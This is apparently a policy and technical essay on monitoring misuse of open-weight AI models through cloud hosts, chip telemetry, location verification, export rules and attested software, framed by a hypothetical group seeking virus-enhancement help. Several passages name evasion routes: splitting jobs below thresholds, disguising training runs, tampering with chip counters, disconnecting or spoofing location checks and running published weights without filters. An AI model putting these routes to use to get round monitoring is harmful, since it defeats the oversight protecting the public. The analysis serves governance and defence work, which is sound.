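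*Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) already noted this difficulty for oversight. Cloud companies compete on privacy, and some had designed products that made it technically impossible for them to look at a customer's data. A law requiring hosts to read prompts would therefore have to restrict confidential computing or accept a large exception for anyone who pays for it.

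### The same misuse on each service

Suppose a small group wants help making a virus spread more easily and chooses the open-weight model Kimi K3. The group needs only an account to use the model on a managed endpoint, but it needs a lot of hardware to run the model itself. At four bits per parameter, the model's 2.8 trillion parameters take up about 1.4 terabytes. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so 18 would just hold the weights, and three machines with eight chips each would leave some working space. Say the group rents those 24 chips for 100 hours, spread over three weeks, and asks a few hundred questions.

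| Evidence | Managed endpoint | Rented virtual machine | Confidential machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts and answers | Readable as they pass; kept for as long as the contract allows | In memory and perhaps on disk, where the host does not look | Encrypted against the host |
| Model | Known, since the host runs it | Not reported; a download of over a terabyte is a hint | Not reported; the same hint |
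| Customer | Account and payment details | Account and payment details | Account and payment details |
| Amount of use | Tokens for each request | 24 chips for 100 hours, mostly idle | 24 chips for 100 hours, mostly idle |
| What remains a month later | Any logs that have not expired | Invoice and network records; the disk, if nobody deleted it | Invoice and network records; any disk is unreadable without the customer's key |

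Of these services, only the managed endpoint might let the host discover the project on its own. A biology classifier could flag the first prompt, and a reviewer could then read the rest. On the rented machines, the host sees an invoice much like one for a start-up that spent three weeks testing a customer-service chatbot. Idle time might suggest that only a few people were using the model, but the start-up's machines would show similar idle time.

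If the police already suspected the group, the host's records would be more useful. With a warrant and some luck, investigators could have the host preserve the ordinary virtual machine's memory and disk before the group deleted them. For the confidential machine, they could show that the group had rented 24 chips at the relevant time, which might support other evidence but would prove very little alone.

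### Know-your-customer checks and the four roles for hosts

The best-known proposals for monitoring through hosts start from the records that hosts already have. Egan and Heim proposed that the US government require KYC checks from companies that supply very large amounts of computing power. A host would identify the customer, its directors and its ultimate owners, and check the answers against government registries. It would ask for a general description of the purpose, find out about anyone the customer was subletting to, and keep watching for changes. A customer that had rented chips to run a model but seemed to be training one would be a warning sign. The host would report customers who fit a high-risk profile defined by the government.

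These checks would apply only above a threshold, measured in total calculations. A host can work this out without seeing any data, because it bills by the hour:

operations ≤ number of chips × seconds rented × each chip's top speed

An H100 can do about 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second, so the virus group's 24 chips could do at most about 9 × 10<sup>21</sup> operations in 100 hours. Egan and Heim suggested setting the initial threshold at the amount of computing used to train models such as GPT-4, whose training cost an estimated $50 million. A US executive order issued later in 2023, and no longer in force, required developers to report training runs above 10<sup>26</sup> operations. The group's total would be less than one ten-thousandth of that.

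Egan and Heim noted that less advanced models already raised concerns about chemical and biological weapons, but they rejected a threshold low enough to catch every such use because it would burden the industry and collect too much information to be useful. They wanted the government to know who was building the most powerful models. A high threshold makes sense for that purpose, although they expected some customers to split a job into smaller pieces to stay below it, as bank customers did when US banks had to report transactions above $10,000.

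Heim and colleagues developed the idea into four roles. As securers, hosts protect models and data from theft. As record-keepers, they track how much computing power each customer uses. As verifiers, they check customers' identities and some of what customers report about their work. As enforcers, they cut off customers who break the rules.

Heim and colleagues consider record-keeping and cutting off accounts highly feasible, since hosts already do both. Cutting off accounts partly restores the control that a developer loses by releasing an open-weight model, because a host can switch off the machine running a downloaded copy if it knows which machine that is. However, they found that a host cannot block a particular model, or verify details such as the training data, without looking at the customer's code or data.

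This proposal also fits poorly with monitoring everyday use. Heim and colleagues define computing companies as those that rent out hardware for customers to use as they like. They exclude managed endpoints, which offer ready-made models, although they add that the same roles could be useful there. Yet the host can read prompts on a managed endpoint and normally can't on a rented machine. This scope is reasonable for overseeing training, which happens on rented machines, but a scheme for catching misuse of open-weight models would have to begin with managed endpoints.

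### Telling training from inference, and harm from help

A host needs workload classification to verify anything about a rented machine without reading the customer's data. Workload classification means inferring what kind of computation the machine is doing from outside measurements. Heim and colleagues think hosts could probably do this for the largest jobs, both training and inference, with information they mostly already have.

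Training and inference look different to a host because they use the hardware differently. In a large training run, thousands of chips each process part of a batch of text, calculate how the weights should change, and exchange the results before moving on to the next batch. This produces heavy, regular traffic between the chips for weeks. In inference, the weights stay fixed. Each copy of the model needs comparatively few chips, different copies exchange little data, and the load rises and falls as requests arrive. The host may have a good idea of which to expect before the job starts because, as Egan and Heim point out, customers specify the type of cluster and the networking between chips when they order, and these tend to differ by purpose.

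Harmful and harmless prompts produce no such difference. To process one token, a model performs roughly two operations, a multiplication and an addition, for each parameter it uses, plus some work that depends on the length of the text so far. The amount of work does not depend on what the token means. A question about how a vaccine blocks a virus and a question about how to get the virus past the vaccine take almost exactly the same amount of work and draw about the same power, if they and their answers are equally long. They differ in the values of the numbers that the chip multiplies, and a host that measures only power, traffic and time does not have those values.

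Many large models offer a slightly better clue. In a mixture-of-experts model, each token passes through only some parts of the network, called experts, and the choice depends on the text. Ansari describes a proposal to log which experts a model uses and infer from the pattern whether it is, say, writing code or recalling facts. He expects this to be feasible within two or three years, but none of the companies he studied offers it. Even if they did, it would be of limited help, because the logs come from inside the running model, and a company that has them can normally read the prompt anyway. The categories are also very broad, so writing ransomware and writing a payroll system would both count as writing code.

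Heim and colleagues list resistance to evasion among the unsolved problems of workload classification. A customer might disguise a training run by breaking up its regular rhythm or spreading it over several hosts, which would slow it somewhat. Someone asking a model for help with a weapon would not need to disguise anything, because the machine looks like any other running that model.

### How ready the tools are

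Ansari's survey of tools for governing inference, published in September 2026, is the broadest so far. He sorted twenty mechanisms into monitoring, verification and enforcement, and rated each on a four-point scale. He rated fifteen as "currently deployable", two as near-term, two as needing more research and one as "speculative". He relied mainly on the May 2026 product documentation of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google's Vertex AI, and looked at Amazon's Bedrock in less depth. Where sources disagreed, he took the more pessimistic view.

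Four of the six monitoring mechanisms are "deployable", meaning that a major company has the underlying technology in commercial use. They are token counts, a finer breakdown of where those tokens went, records of the region that served a request, and account identity with request tracing. Even these may fall well short of a system that a regulator could rely on. Of the other two, expert logging is near-term, and measuring the power and cost of each inference is speculative. These two come closest to observing the computation itself, and no company in the survey sells either.

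Ansari assigned the ratings himself. A second person independently rated seven of the twenty, chosen at random, and agreed exactly on five. On the other two, the second rater was one step more pessimistic. The weighted kappa, which gives credit for near misses, is 0.74, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. The unweighted kappa is 0.53. Ansari warns against making much of either number, and with only seven items, one more disagreement would have changed both noticeably. The check suggests little more than that the ratings are not eccentric.

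He then asked how each mechanism would hold up against different adversaries. The two that matter most for open-weight models are users, who send prompts to a service that someone else runs, and deployers, who run the model. The table shows how many of the twenty mechanisms he rated adequate against each.

| Adversary | Low capability | Medium capability | State-level capability |
|---|---|---|---|
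| User | 13 | 6 | 3 |
| Deployer | 9 | 2 | 0 |

The virus group moves from the top row to the bottom row when it stops using the managed endpoint and rents its own machines. Ansari rated seventeen mechanisms inadequate and three partly effective against a state that runs the model itself. Two of the three, trusted execution environments and the signing of a model's tool calls, depend on cryptography that even a state would find hard to forge. The third is rate limiting, which Ansari rated partly effective because the state would still need a commercial platform to work at commercial scale. That rating seems generous, since a government with its own data centre would not need one.

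All of these ratings are based on large commercial providers that publish their documentation and mostly sell models through managed services. Ansari treats open-weight models on private or consumer hardware as a gap in coverage and does not rate them separately. His fifteen deployable mechanisms are therefore good evidence that a large host could monitor its own endpoints if a law required it, but hardly any evidence that it could monitor a customer who runs a model themselves on a rented machine.

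### The November 2026 rules on remote access to chips

While researchers were discussing what hosts could do, the US government gave many of them a legal duty to know their customers. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export-control agency, put new rules into force on November 19, 2026. They deal with a gap in earlier controls. As National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) recounts, Chinese companies could not lawfully buy the most advanced American AI chips, but it appeared that they could rent time on the same chips in data centres elsewhere, and demand for chips duly rose in Malaysia and its neighbours. (BIS now maintains that such rentals had been illegal since 2023, which will have surprised some of the companies concerned.)

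Under BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), an exporter needs a licence to supply advanced chips if it knows that they are going to a data centre that provides a "significant volume" of computing power to certain companies. These are companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo, such as China, Russia, Iran or North Korea. If a foreign data centre later starts to supply such a company on that scale, its owner or operator needs a licence, even if it had no part in importing the chips.

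Exporters must ask a foreign data centre about its customers, and the data centre must run know-your-customer (KYC) checks to find out who those customers are and who directly or indirectly owns them. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), BIS also expects exporters to keep records of the data centre's checks. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains that if a data centre will not or cannot answer, its supplier is presumed to know of a prohibited use unless the supplier resolves the doubt before going ahead.

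The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", BIS's measure of a chip's computing power, summed across all the chips concerned. This equals about 750 H100 chips, according to a TechCrunch calculation cited in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Data centres that share work as a single system count together, so a host cannot avoid the rule just by spreading a customer's chips over several buildings. Unlike Egan and Heim's threshold, this one measures capacity regardless of how long the customer uses it, so it covers running models as well as training them.

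The rule depends little on what the customer does with the chips. Supplying computing power to a company from a restricted country triggers the licence requirement, whatever that company uses it for. BIS nevertheless calls the rule an "end-use control" and justifies it with fears of weapons of mass destruction, cyber-espionage and disinformation. The use does matter for customers from other countries, because the rule covers them if they use the chips to train models for the restricted companies or to supply models to them.

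The one real exception to the licence requirement is for computing power that serves only a commercial recommender system, such as the software an online shop uses to suggest products. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the definition excludes anything designed or used to generate new content. To rely on the exception, the supplier has to tell BIS who the customer is, how much computing power it gets and what checks the supplier made. Somebody may eventually want to verify that a cluster runs only a recommender system, and workload classification would be a natural way to try. As BIS describes it, the rule does not require such a test, nor does it require data centres to read prompts or look for misuse.

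Some hosts may ask more about purpose anyway. To reduce their legal risk, the law firm Katten advises data centres to obtain statements from customers about how they will use the chips, and to write audit and termination rights into their contracts. A false statement would be about as hard to detect as Egan and Heim expected. The rule may also change. BIS is taking comments until January 19, 2027. WilmerHale doubts that the agency has the authority for all of it, because BIS earlier advised that selling computing capacity as a service fell outside its regulations, and a bill to extend its powers has not passed.

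If the rule survives unchanged, the virus group can still rent its 24 chips. That number would be far below the threshold even if a Chinese company owned the group. If the group has no ties to the listed countries, it could rent ten thousand chips without its host having to apply for a licence.

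## What a chip can report about its own use

Every prompt and answer passes through a machine's chips as numbers, even if the host that rents out the machine promises not to look inside it. Today's AI chips measure how much work they do but keep none of its content. With outside help, they can also show roughly where they are, and the US Congress is close to requiring location checks for exported chips.

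### What the counters count

Manufacturers build sensors and counters into AI chips so that engineers can find faults and tune programs. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, which came out five months before his survey of inference, cites a RAND study of what Nvidia's H100 already measures. The list includes arithmetic operations, instructions, memory accesses, traffic to other chips and power. Each H100 also holds a secret key from the factory, which it can use to sign messages. An outsider who checks the signature can be fairly sure which chip sent the message. (The signed reports of loaded software that confidential computing relies on work in a similar way, and are called remote attestation.)

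| Reading | What it suggests | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Which chip this is | Who is using it |
| Load | When the chip is busy | What it is busy with |
| Power and temperature | How hard the chip is working | Whether the work is AI at all |
| Memory in use | An upper limit on the size of the model | The actual size, since inference programs often reserve most of the free memory |
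| Traffic between chips | How many chips are working together | What they are working on |
| Count of operations | The total amount of computation | Which model did it, and for what |

These readings do not reveal the meaning of a text, because a language model does nearly all its work by multiplying lists of numbers by large tables of weights, called matrices. Take a tiny matrix with the rows (2, 1) and (0, 3), and suppose that a word from a poem reaches it as the pair (1, 4). The chip multiplies and adds along each row:

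2 × 1 + 1 × 4 = 6 and 0 × 1 + 3 × 4 = 12

Now suppose that a piece of malware reaches the same matrix as the pair (5, 2):

2 × 5 + 1 × 2 = 12 and 0 × 5 + 3 × 2 = 6

The results differ, but the chip did four multiplications and two additions each time, using the same four weights. An operation counter would go up by six in both cases. Real matrices have millions of weights, and the model uses the same ones to write poems and malware.

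A count of operations does not identify which model ran. A model performs about two operations per parameter for each token, so one with 32 billion parameters needs about 32 trillion operations to process 500 tokens. A model with 4 billion parameters needs the same number to process 4,000 tokens.

Ansari cites a warning from the Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry group, that an attacker who measures a protected processor's power use accurately enough can infer something about the data inside. But such attacks typically use very detailed measurements of a known program's power use to extract a secret such as a cryptographic key. Reading a conversation from a graph of a chip's power use would be far harder.

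A future chip could in principle copy prompts instead of counting operations. But before text reaches the chip, software turns each token into a number, its place in the model's vocabulary, and different models number their vocabularies differently. A monitor would have to identify which model was running, find the right numbers among many gigabytes of other data, turn them back into words and assess the text. None of the twenty mechanisms in Ansari's April survey is designed to monitor content in hardware this way.

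The counters are more useful for identifying broad types of work. Ansari reports that classifiers have identified AI training with 95% accuracy across ten model designs, using power, network traffic and the load on the chips. Those tests took place in cooperative settings, where customers were not disguising their work. Power alone is weaker evidence, because other work can also draw heavy power for weeks. Training the language model BLOOM drew about 150 kilowatts on average, but a climate simulation can have a similarly sustained load. Ansari found no published study of how often a power-based detector would raise a false alarm.

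Someone who controls the machine may be able to tamper with the chip's readings. Engineers designed the H100's counters for debugging, and anyone with access to the chip's built-in software (firmware) can reach them. Ansari therefore considers them the weakest basis for monitoring a determined adversary.

### Finding a chip by the delay in its reply

A chip has no reliable way to determine its own location. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* explains that GPS signals are too weak to get through the walls of a data centre and are easy to fake. The leading alternative relies on the fact that no signal can travel faster than light. It works as follows:

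1. A "landmark" server at a known location sends the chip a fresh random number.
2. The chip signs the number with its secret key and sends it back.
3. The server checks that the signature belongs to the right chip and records how long the reply took.
4. The server uses the delay to calculate the greatest distance at which the chip could be.

The calculation is:

greatest distance = signal speed × round-trip time ÷ 2

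Signals in optical fibre travel about 200,000 kilometres a second, or 2,000 kilometres in 10 milliseconds. A chip that replies to a server within 10 milliseconds is therefore within about 1,000 kilometres of it, since the signal has to travel there and back.

Suppose an exporter has a licence to send a chip to Kuala Lumpur, but a smuggler takes it to Shenzhen, about 2,500 kilometres away. A server in Kuala Lumpur would receive the chip's reply over fibre at least 25 milliseconds after sending a request. The smuggler can add delay, which makes the chip look farther away, but can't remove any. An accomplice in Kuala Lumpur can't prepare replies in advance either, because the server picks a new random number each time. Radio signals travel through air about 50% faster than signals travel through fibre, so a cautious official would conclude from a 10-millisecond reply only that the chip is within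 1,500 kilometres, which still rules out Shenzhen.

Distance is harder to measure precisely. Cables rarely run straight, and each millisecond that the chip spends signing the number adds 100 kilometres to its apparent distance. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, puts the accuracy at about 20 miles at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). That accuracy would require a reply within about a third of a millisecond by the formula above, and therefore a server very close to the chip. A radius of 1,000 kilometres is enough to show that a chip is in Malaysia rather than mainland China, but not that it is in a data centre in Hanoi, which is less than 200 kilometres from the Chinese border.

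The method also depends on the secret key staying inside the chip. Someone who extracted it could have another machine in Kuala Lumpur answer in place of the smuggled chip. Disconnecting the chip from the internet would be easier. The server would then get no reply, which is suspicious but doesn't show where the chip has gone.

Cost is unlikely to be the obstacle. Ansari cites an estimate of under $1 million over several years for a software-only system with several dozen landmark servers. Transformer reports a higher estimate from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, of $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year, based on 100 to 500 servers at about $25,000 each. A demonstration on H100 chips used servers that Google already rents out, so a full system might not need many new ones.

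This method locates the chip, not its user, no matter how precise it is. A chip in Kuala Lumpur can pass every location check while a customer in Shenzhen rents time on it. BIS's November rules address this gap.

### What the Chip Security Act would require

US lawmakers introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025 to detect chips that smugglers divert to China and other restricted countries. The bill has changed a good deal since, but the original Senate version would have required location verification for exported AI chips within 180 days, according to PolicyRisk's *Chip Security Act*. The U.S. Congress text of that version would also have required licence holders to promptly report credible information that a chip was in the wrong place, had gone to the wrong user or had been the target of tampering.

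Representative Bill Huizenga offered a later version in June 2026 as an amendment to the House's annual defence bill. Huizenga (2026), in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, gives the Commerce Department a year to require a "chip security mechanism" for covered exports. The mechanism has to make it possible to verify whether someone has illegally diverted a chip to a country of concern. It can take any of four forms:

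- periodic inspections or inventories at the customer's site
- periodic statements from a US-based or otherwise reliable company that it can account for all the chips
- timed signals to a landmark server
- another method that the department finds gives significant confidence

An exporter might therefore comply without any chip reporting its location. The department may keep a record of each exported chip's location and current user. Its final rule may also require companies to report failed checks, though the amendment does not oblige the department to require this. The requirements cover chips for data centres and do not apply to chips inside the United States.

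The amendment also lists things it does not direct the department to do, including requiring a kill switch, requiring "geofencing" (which stops a chip from working outside a set area) and mandating location checks that need physical changes to the hardware. *The Chip Security Act*, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund's defence of an earlier version, describes that version as explicitly forbidding kill switches and backdoors. The June wording is weaker. It prevents anyone from reading the Act as an instruction to require a kill switch, but leaves the department's other powers intact.

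The provision most relevant to monitoring use is a study of possible later requirements. An earlier text on the House China Select Committee's website required the study to examine "workload verification methods", which are ways to check what kind of computation a chip is doing. Huizenga's amendment no longer mentions workload verification, but it still calls for a study of ways to prevent tampering and of any other method the department thinks appropriate for preventing "unauthorized use, access, or exploitation" of chips. Congress would therefore no longer require the department to consider workload verification, though a future commerce secretary could probably still study it under that wording, and the department could later require improved mechanisms that the study identified.

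The study would not be due until two years after the Act became law, and the department would then have up to two more years to impose any new requirement. In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026) objects to the long deadlines in the version that a House committee approved in March. Rehman, who disclaims any legal expertise, also points out that "periodic" inspections need not be random, so a customer who knew the date could move incriminating equipment beforehand. Huizenga's June amendment keeps the word "periodic".

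The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimates that administering the March version of the bill would take the equivalent of ten full-time staff and cost $12 million through 2031. That could pay for writing rules and processing licences, but probably not for a large team of inspectors.

The Act is now likely to become law. On December 4, 2026, Bloomberg's Maggie Eastland reported that Senator Tim Scott, the last lawmaker whose approval it needed, had agreed to include it in the final defence bill. Her sources said that the Act and two related measures had changed little. Congress had not yet released the final text or voted on it, but it has passed a defence bill every year for half a century.

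### Fleet Intelligence

Nvidia already sells chips that can do some of the reporting the Act might call for. It announced a monitoring service, now called Fleet Intelligence, in December 2025. Nvidia described the service as optional and said its chips had no tracking hardware, kill switches or backdoors.

A data-centre operator installs a small program, called an agent, on each machine. The agent sends readings to an online dashboard that shows how busy and how hot the chips are, how much power they draw and whether they have faults. Nvidia says the agent collects only machine data and cannot change the machine's settings, and it has published the agent's code so that customers can check. On its two newest generations of chips, Blackwell and Vera Rubin, the service also checks each day that the chip is genuine and that nobody has altered its firmware. That check doesn't work on the older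 generation that includes the H100.

The dashboard can group machines by place, but Nvidia's *Fleet Intelligence User Guide (v1.1)* tells customers to create these groups and assign machines to them by hand. Neither the guide nor Nvidia's introduction to the service describes a timed exchange with a landmark server. Customer-entered labels help an honest operator track its equipment, but an auditor looking for smuggled chips would need better evidence.

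On November 30, 2026, Nvidia made Fleet Intelligence compulsory for some customers, days before its chief executive, Jensen Huang, was due to testify in Congress. CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* reports that some overseas AI cloud companies, known as "neoclouds", will have to use the service to verify their chips' identity and location for Commerce Department audits. Nvidia will also check customers' sites after delivery. It said that the service covered more than 100,000 data-centre chips. Nvidia's own cloud service, by comparison, runs hundreds of thousands.

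Voltgrid News found no start date for the requirement, and TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* found no enforcement procedure or penalty for customers who fail to comply. Korea JoongAng Daily's *Nvidia tightens chip tracking ahead of Huang's congressional appearance* quotes TechCrunch as reporting that the software does not provide data directly to Nvidia and cannot by itself identify smuggled stock. However, the agent sends its readings to a service that Nvidia runs, and Nvidia says that it gathers anonymous data on faults, so TechCrunch presumably meant that Nvidia does not inspect individual customers' records. The software's inability to identify smuggled stock is a more serious weakness, because a smuggler can leave the agent off the machine.

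### The industry's objections

The semiconductor industry fought the Chip Security Act for more than a year, at first by questioning whether the technology would work. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026), Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor of the Act, recalled Nvidia's representatives reacting in private with "yeah, of course we can do this", though they never put it in writing. Nvidia did not confirm his account.

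Trade associations also argued that the technology should first be tested at global scale. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for the Act, replies that companies cannot oppose deployment and then cite the lack of deployment against it. This is fair, but a demonstration on a few H100 chips does not show how often a worldwide system would raise false alarms. Since Nvidia now requires some customers to verify their chips' location, Nvidia and its allies can no longer easily argue that verifying location is infeasible.

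Some data centres have no internet connection, so their chips could not answer a landmark server. The Act allows inspections or company statements instead. This deals with the legal problem, but the chips are then no longer checked automatically. Timed signals are harder to evade than the other options, according to Infobae, citing MIT Technology Review. CSET concluded in September that they were also the cheapest.

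The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* objects that the mechanisms the act would require would give attackers new weaknesses to exploit. Supporters reply that location checks need only a software update and can use the secure channels chips already use to prove their identity. That reduces the risk but doesn't remove it, since any new software can contain flaws. Huizenga's amendment does not direct the department to require anything that would meaningfully undermine a chip's security.

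The commercial objection to tracking American chips is that foreign customers will buy from China instead. The Action Fund argues that tracking would let the United States safely sell more chips in countries where it would otherwise fear smuggling, because it could verify where they are. Huizenga's amendment makes some allowance for both arguments. It asks the Commerce Department to consider looser export rules for chips with security mechanisms, and lets the department waive the requirements if they put an undue burden on American competitiveness.

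Monitoring what chips do would probably meet much stronger resistance than checking where they are. When the bill still included a study of workload verification, DQIndia's *The Unintended Consequence of the Chip Security Act* argued that even hinting at reports to the US government on customers' computing tasks would worry friendly governments and companies. A foreign hospital might accept a check that its chips are still in the building, but object to a report on what it does with them. Nvidia's change of position on location checks is therefore weak evidence that it would accept workload verification.

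### A licence to operate a chip

The Chip Security Act would help to locate a chip, but would not let anyone switch off a smuggled one. Infobae reports that Foster plans to go further next year with a bill that would require advanced chips to have a licence to operate and to check it before coming online.

Ansari describes several ways this could work. In one design, by the researcher James Petrie, the chip generates a random number and sends it to a licensing authority. The authority replies with a signed licence for a certain amount of computation, and the chip checks the signature against a key built permanently into its circuits. Each operation uses up part of this allowance. When it reaches zero, the chip stops working until it gets a new licence.

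To make this hard to bypass, Petrie would spread about 10,000 small security circuits across the chip, each with up to 40,000 transistors. Together they would need about 400 million transistors, or 0.5% of the H100's 80 billion. Ansari doubts that 40,000 transistors leave enough room to protect a circuit against attackers who measure its power use or disturb its voltage. A less drastic RAND design would slow a chip without a valid licence to 1% of its normal performance.

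Such a licence would restore some of the control developers lose by publishing a model's weights. An authority could refuse to renew a known misuser's licence, whatever model they were running, much as Anthropic bans an account. But it would first have to learn of the misuse. The licence limits how much a chip can compute, and a hospital could use up the same allowance as a weapons programme. If the authority asked applicants to state their purpose, it would face the same difficulty as a host that asks its customers.

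A chip that stops working when its licence expires has something very like a kill switch, so Foster's plan goes well beyond what the Chip Security Act would direct the Commerce Department to require. Ansari thinks many countries would reject a system that let a foreign government disable their chips. Designers have proposed sharing the decision to disable chips among several governments, but nobody has worked out in detail how that would operate.

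### How ready the hardware is

Ansari's April survey covers twenty mechanisms for governing AI through hardware, sorted and rated as in his later survey of inference. Some mechanisms have more than one rating, because a simple version may be ready long before a secure one. The table gives the main examples.

| Rating | Meaning | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Currently deployable | Working prototypes or commercial systems exist | Hosts' billing records; workload classification for cooperative customers; rough power monitoring; customs data; physical inspections; closing cloud accounts; export controls |
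| Near-term | Needs engineering but no basic research | KYC checks; location verification by software; a registry of chips; attestation with commercial TEEs |
| Requires R&D | Plausible, but without a working prototype | Secure on-chip counting of operations; proof of how a developer trained a model; off-switches; hardware-enforced licences |
| Speculative | An idea without a clear way to build it | Training runs that several parties must approve cryptographically; chips with built-in networking limits |

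Most of the deployable mechanisms work outside the chip. They rely on invoices, electricity meters, customs forms and inspectors, and even workload classification relies partly on measurements of the whole cluster. The mechanisms in the lower rows of the table depend more on the chip itself, and their technology is less mature.

Ansari's main finding is that the mechanisms most needed to verify an international treaty are also the least mature, particularly secure counting of operations, proof of how a developer trained a model, and enforcement built into the chip. He cites an estimate that on-chip mechanisms would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely enough, or about five and a half to eight years in all. The mechanisms would have to come from the few companies that now dominate advanced chipmaking, and their dominance may not last that long.

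Ansari relied on published sources, and companies may have made more progress than they have disclosed. But faster progress would not necessarily help monitor everyday use, because most of the twenty mechanisms are meant for training. A secure counter could provide the trustworthy total of operations needed for a treaty that limits training, but someone looking for misuse of a finished model needs to know what the operations were for. Ansari found that researchers had not yet produced a comprehensive framework for governing inference, and his September survey took up part of that work.

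### Knowing where the virus group's chips are

If all these tools worked and the virus group rented its 24 chips from a data centre in Kuala Lumpur, an official could confirm that the chips were genuine, were in Malaysia, ran unaltered firmware and had valid licences. The counters would also record when the chips were busy in more detail than the host's invoice.

Fleet Intelligence keeps its readings for 365 days by default, so an investigator could still consult them long after a provider's 30-day prompt logs had expired. But the readings would contain no prompts or anything else that could distinguish the group from the start-up testing its chatbot.

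## Chips that would run only approved software

A chip's counters cannot show whether a model is writing a poem or malware, but a chip can prove which programs it has loaded. Some researchers would therefore have chips run capable models only inside approved software, which would read the prompts and contain the kind of filters and logs that providers of closed models use today. People could still download Kimi K3, but they could no longer run it without the filters, and no employee of the host or the chipmaker would need to see a prompt. AI chips that can prove what they have loaded are already on sale, but no chip on sale blocks models from running outside approved software.

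### How a machine proves what it has loaded

The proof comes from remote attestation by a trusted execution environment (TEE). *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (2026) describes it as proof that a program is running as expected, for someone who cannot inspect the machine directly. Gloria Z (2026) explains the mechanism in *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, which she wrote on a fellowship at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that has proposed a treaty limiting AI training. Simplified, it works like this:

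1. The chipmaker issues a certificate for the secret key that each chip holds from the factory. Anyone can use the certificate to check that a signature came from a genuine chip.
2. When the machine starts, it computes a hash of each program before running it. A hash is a short string calculated from a file, and changing anything in the file changes the hash.
3. The machine folds each hash into a running record called the measurement.
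4. The processor encrypts the protected memory with keys that the host's staff and software cannot reach.
5. An outsider who wants to check the machine sends it a fresh random number.
6. The machine returns a signed report containing the measurement, the versions of its built-in software and the random number, which shows that the report is not an old one.
7. The outsider checks the signature against the maker's certificate, and the measurement against a list of approved software. If both are in order, the outsider sends data that only the protected machine can decrypt.

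The calculation in step 3 is:

new record = hash(old record, hash of the next program)

Each record depends on the one before it, so the final value changes if anyone alters a program, leaves one out or loads them in a different order.

A machine with AI chips needs more than one report, because the model runs mainly on the graphics chips (GPUs), which have their own memory. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes a system in which an Intel processor reports on the virtual machine and Nvidia's chips report on themselves. The GPUs release the session keys only after all the reports pass verification. Speed is only a small obstacle. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) cites a slowdown of under 7% for a Llama model with 8 billion parameters and almost none for one with 70 billion.

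The measurement identifies a program but does not show that the program is trustworthy. Someone has to read the source code and then confirm that the approved file came from it, ideally by rebuilding the file from the code and getting the same hash. Gloria Z notes that most software cannot yet be rebuilt exactly, and that inference software tends to be complicated and secret.

### One prompt on an approved machine

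Suppose a data centre runs Kimi K3 inside approved software, and a member of the virus group asks the model how to make a virus spread more easily. The app on the member's laptop requests a report from the machine, checks it, and encrypts the prompt so that only the protected machine can read it. The host's staff can see that a message has arrived but can't read it.

Inside the machine, the software decrypts the prompt and passes it to a biology classifier before the model receives it. In Gloria Z's sketch, a flagged prompt goes to another protected system, which makes the moderation decision under its own approved rules. If the classifier lets the prompt through, the model answers and an output filter checks the answer. The software then records how much computation the request took, but not the text, in a log that nobody can alter unnoticed. An auditor can request a new report from the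 machine at any time to confirm, without seeing anybody's prompts, that the approved software is loaded.

This would satisfy the fourth premise, that someone in a position to watch can recognise misuse, much better than invoices or counters do, because a program reads every prompt. It would still fall short of what Anthropic can do. The investigators who traced the chikungunya platform started from a blocked prompt, and a log without text or names would have given them almost no leads. The rules could let investigators see flagged prompts, with some loss of privacy, and the hardware would work equally well with or without that access.

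A more basic problem is that the group does not have to use this machine. It can rent its 24 chips, load the published weights and leave out the filters. Petrie and Aarne (2025) point out in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* that, in general, a TEE makes records of a computation harder to falsify but does not stop anyone from running different software.

The developer of a closed model can avoid this problem by keeping the weights encrypted and releasing the key only to machines whose reports it has checked. This doesn't work for an open-weight model, because anyone can already get the unencrypted weights. So something in the machine has to block the model when the filters are missing.

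### Models with certificates

The simplest proposal appeared in August 2026 in a blog post, *What If We Enforced AI Model Safety At the Level Of GPUs?* A GPU would not load a model's weights unless the model had a safety certificate, much as browsers check websites for a certificate. The check would be in CUDA, the closed software through which AI programs use Nvidia's chips. New chips generally need recent versions of CUDA, so a user could avoid the check only by running new models on older chips, at greater expense. Because CUDA is closed, the post's proof of concept uses AMD's protected virtual machines instead.

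The comparison with website certificates has two weaknesses. A certificate lets the browser encrypt the connection and shows that the site controls its address, which the issuer can verify automatically. It does not show that the site is honest, and the post acknowledges that nobody has a comparable test for whether a model is safe. Visitors to a website also want the browser's check to work, whereas a GPU owner who wants to run a model without refusals wants to defeat the check and controls the machine that performs it.

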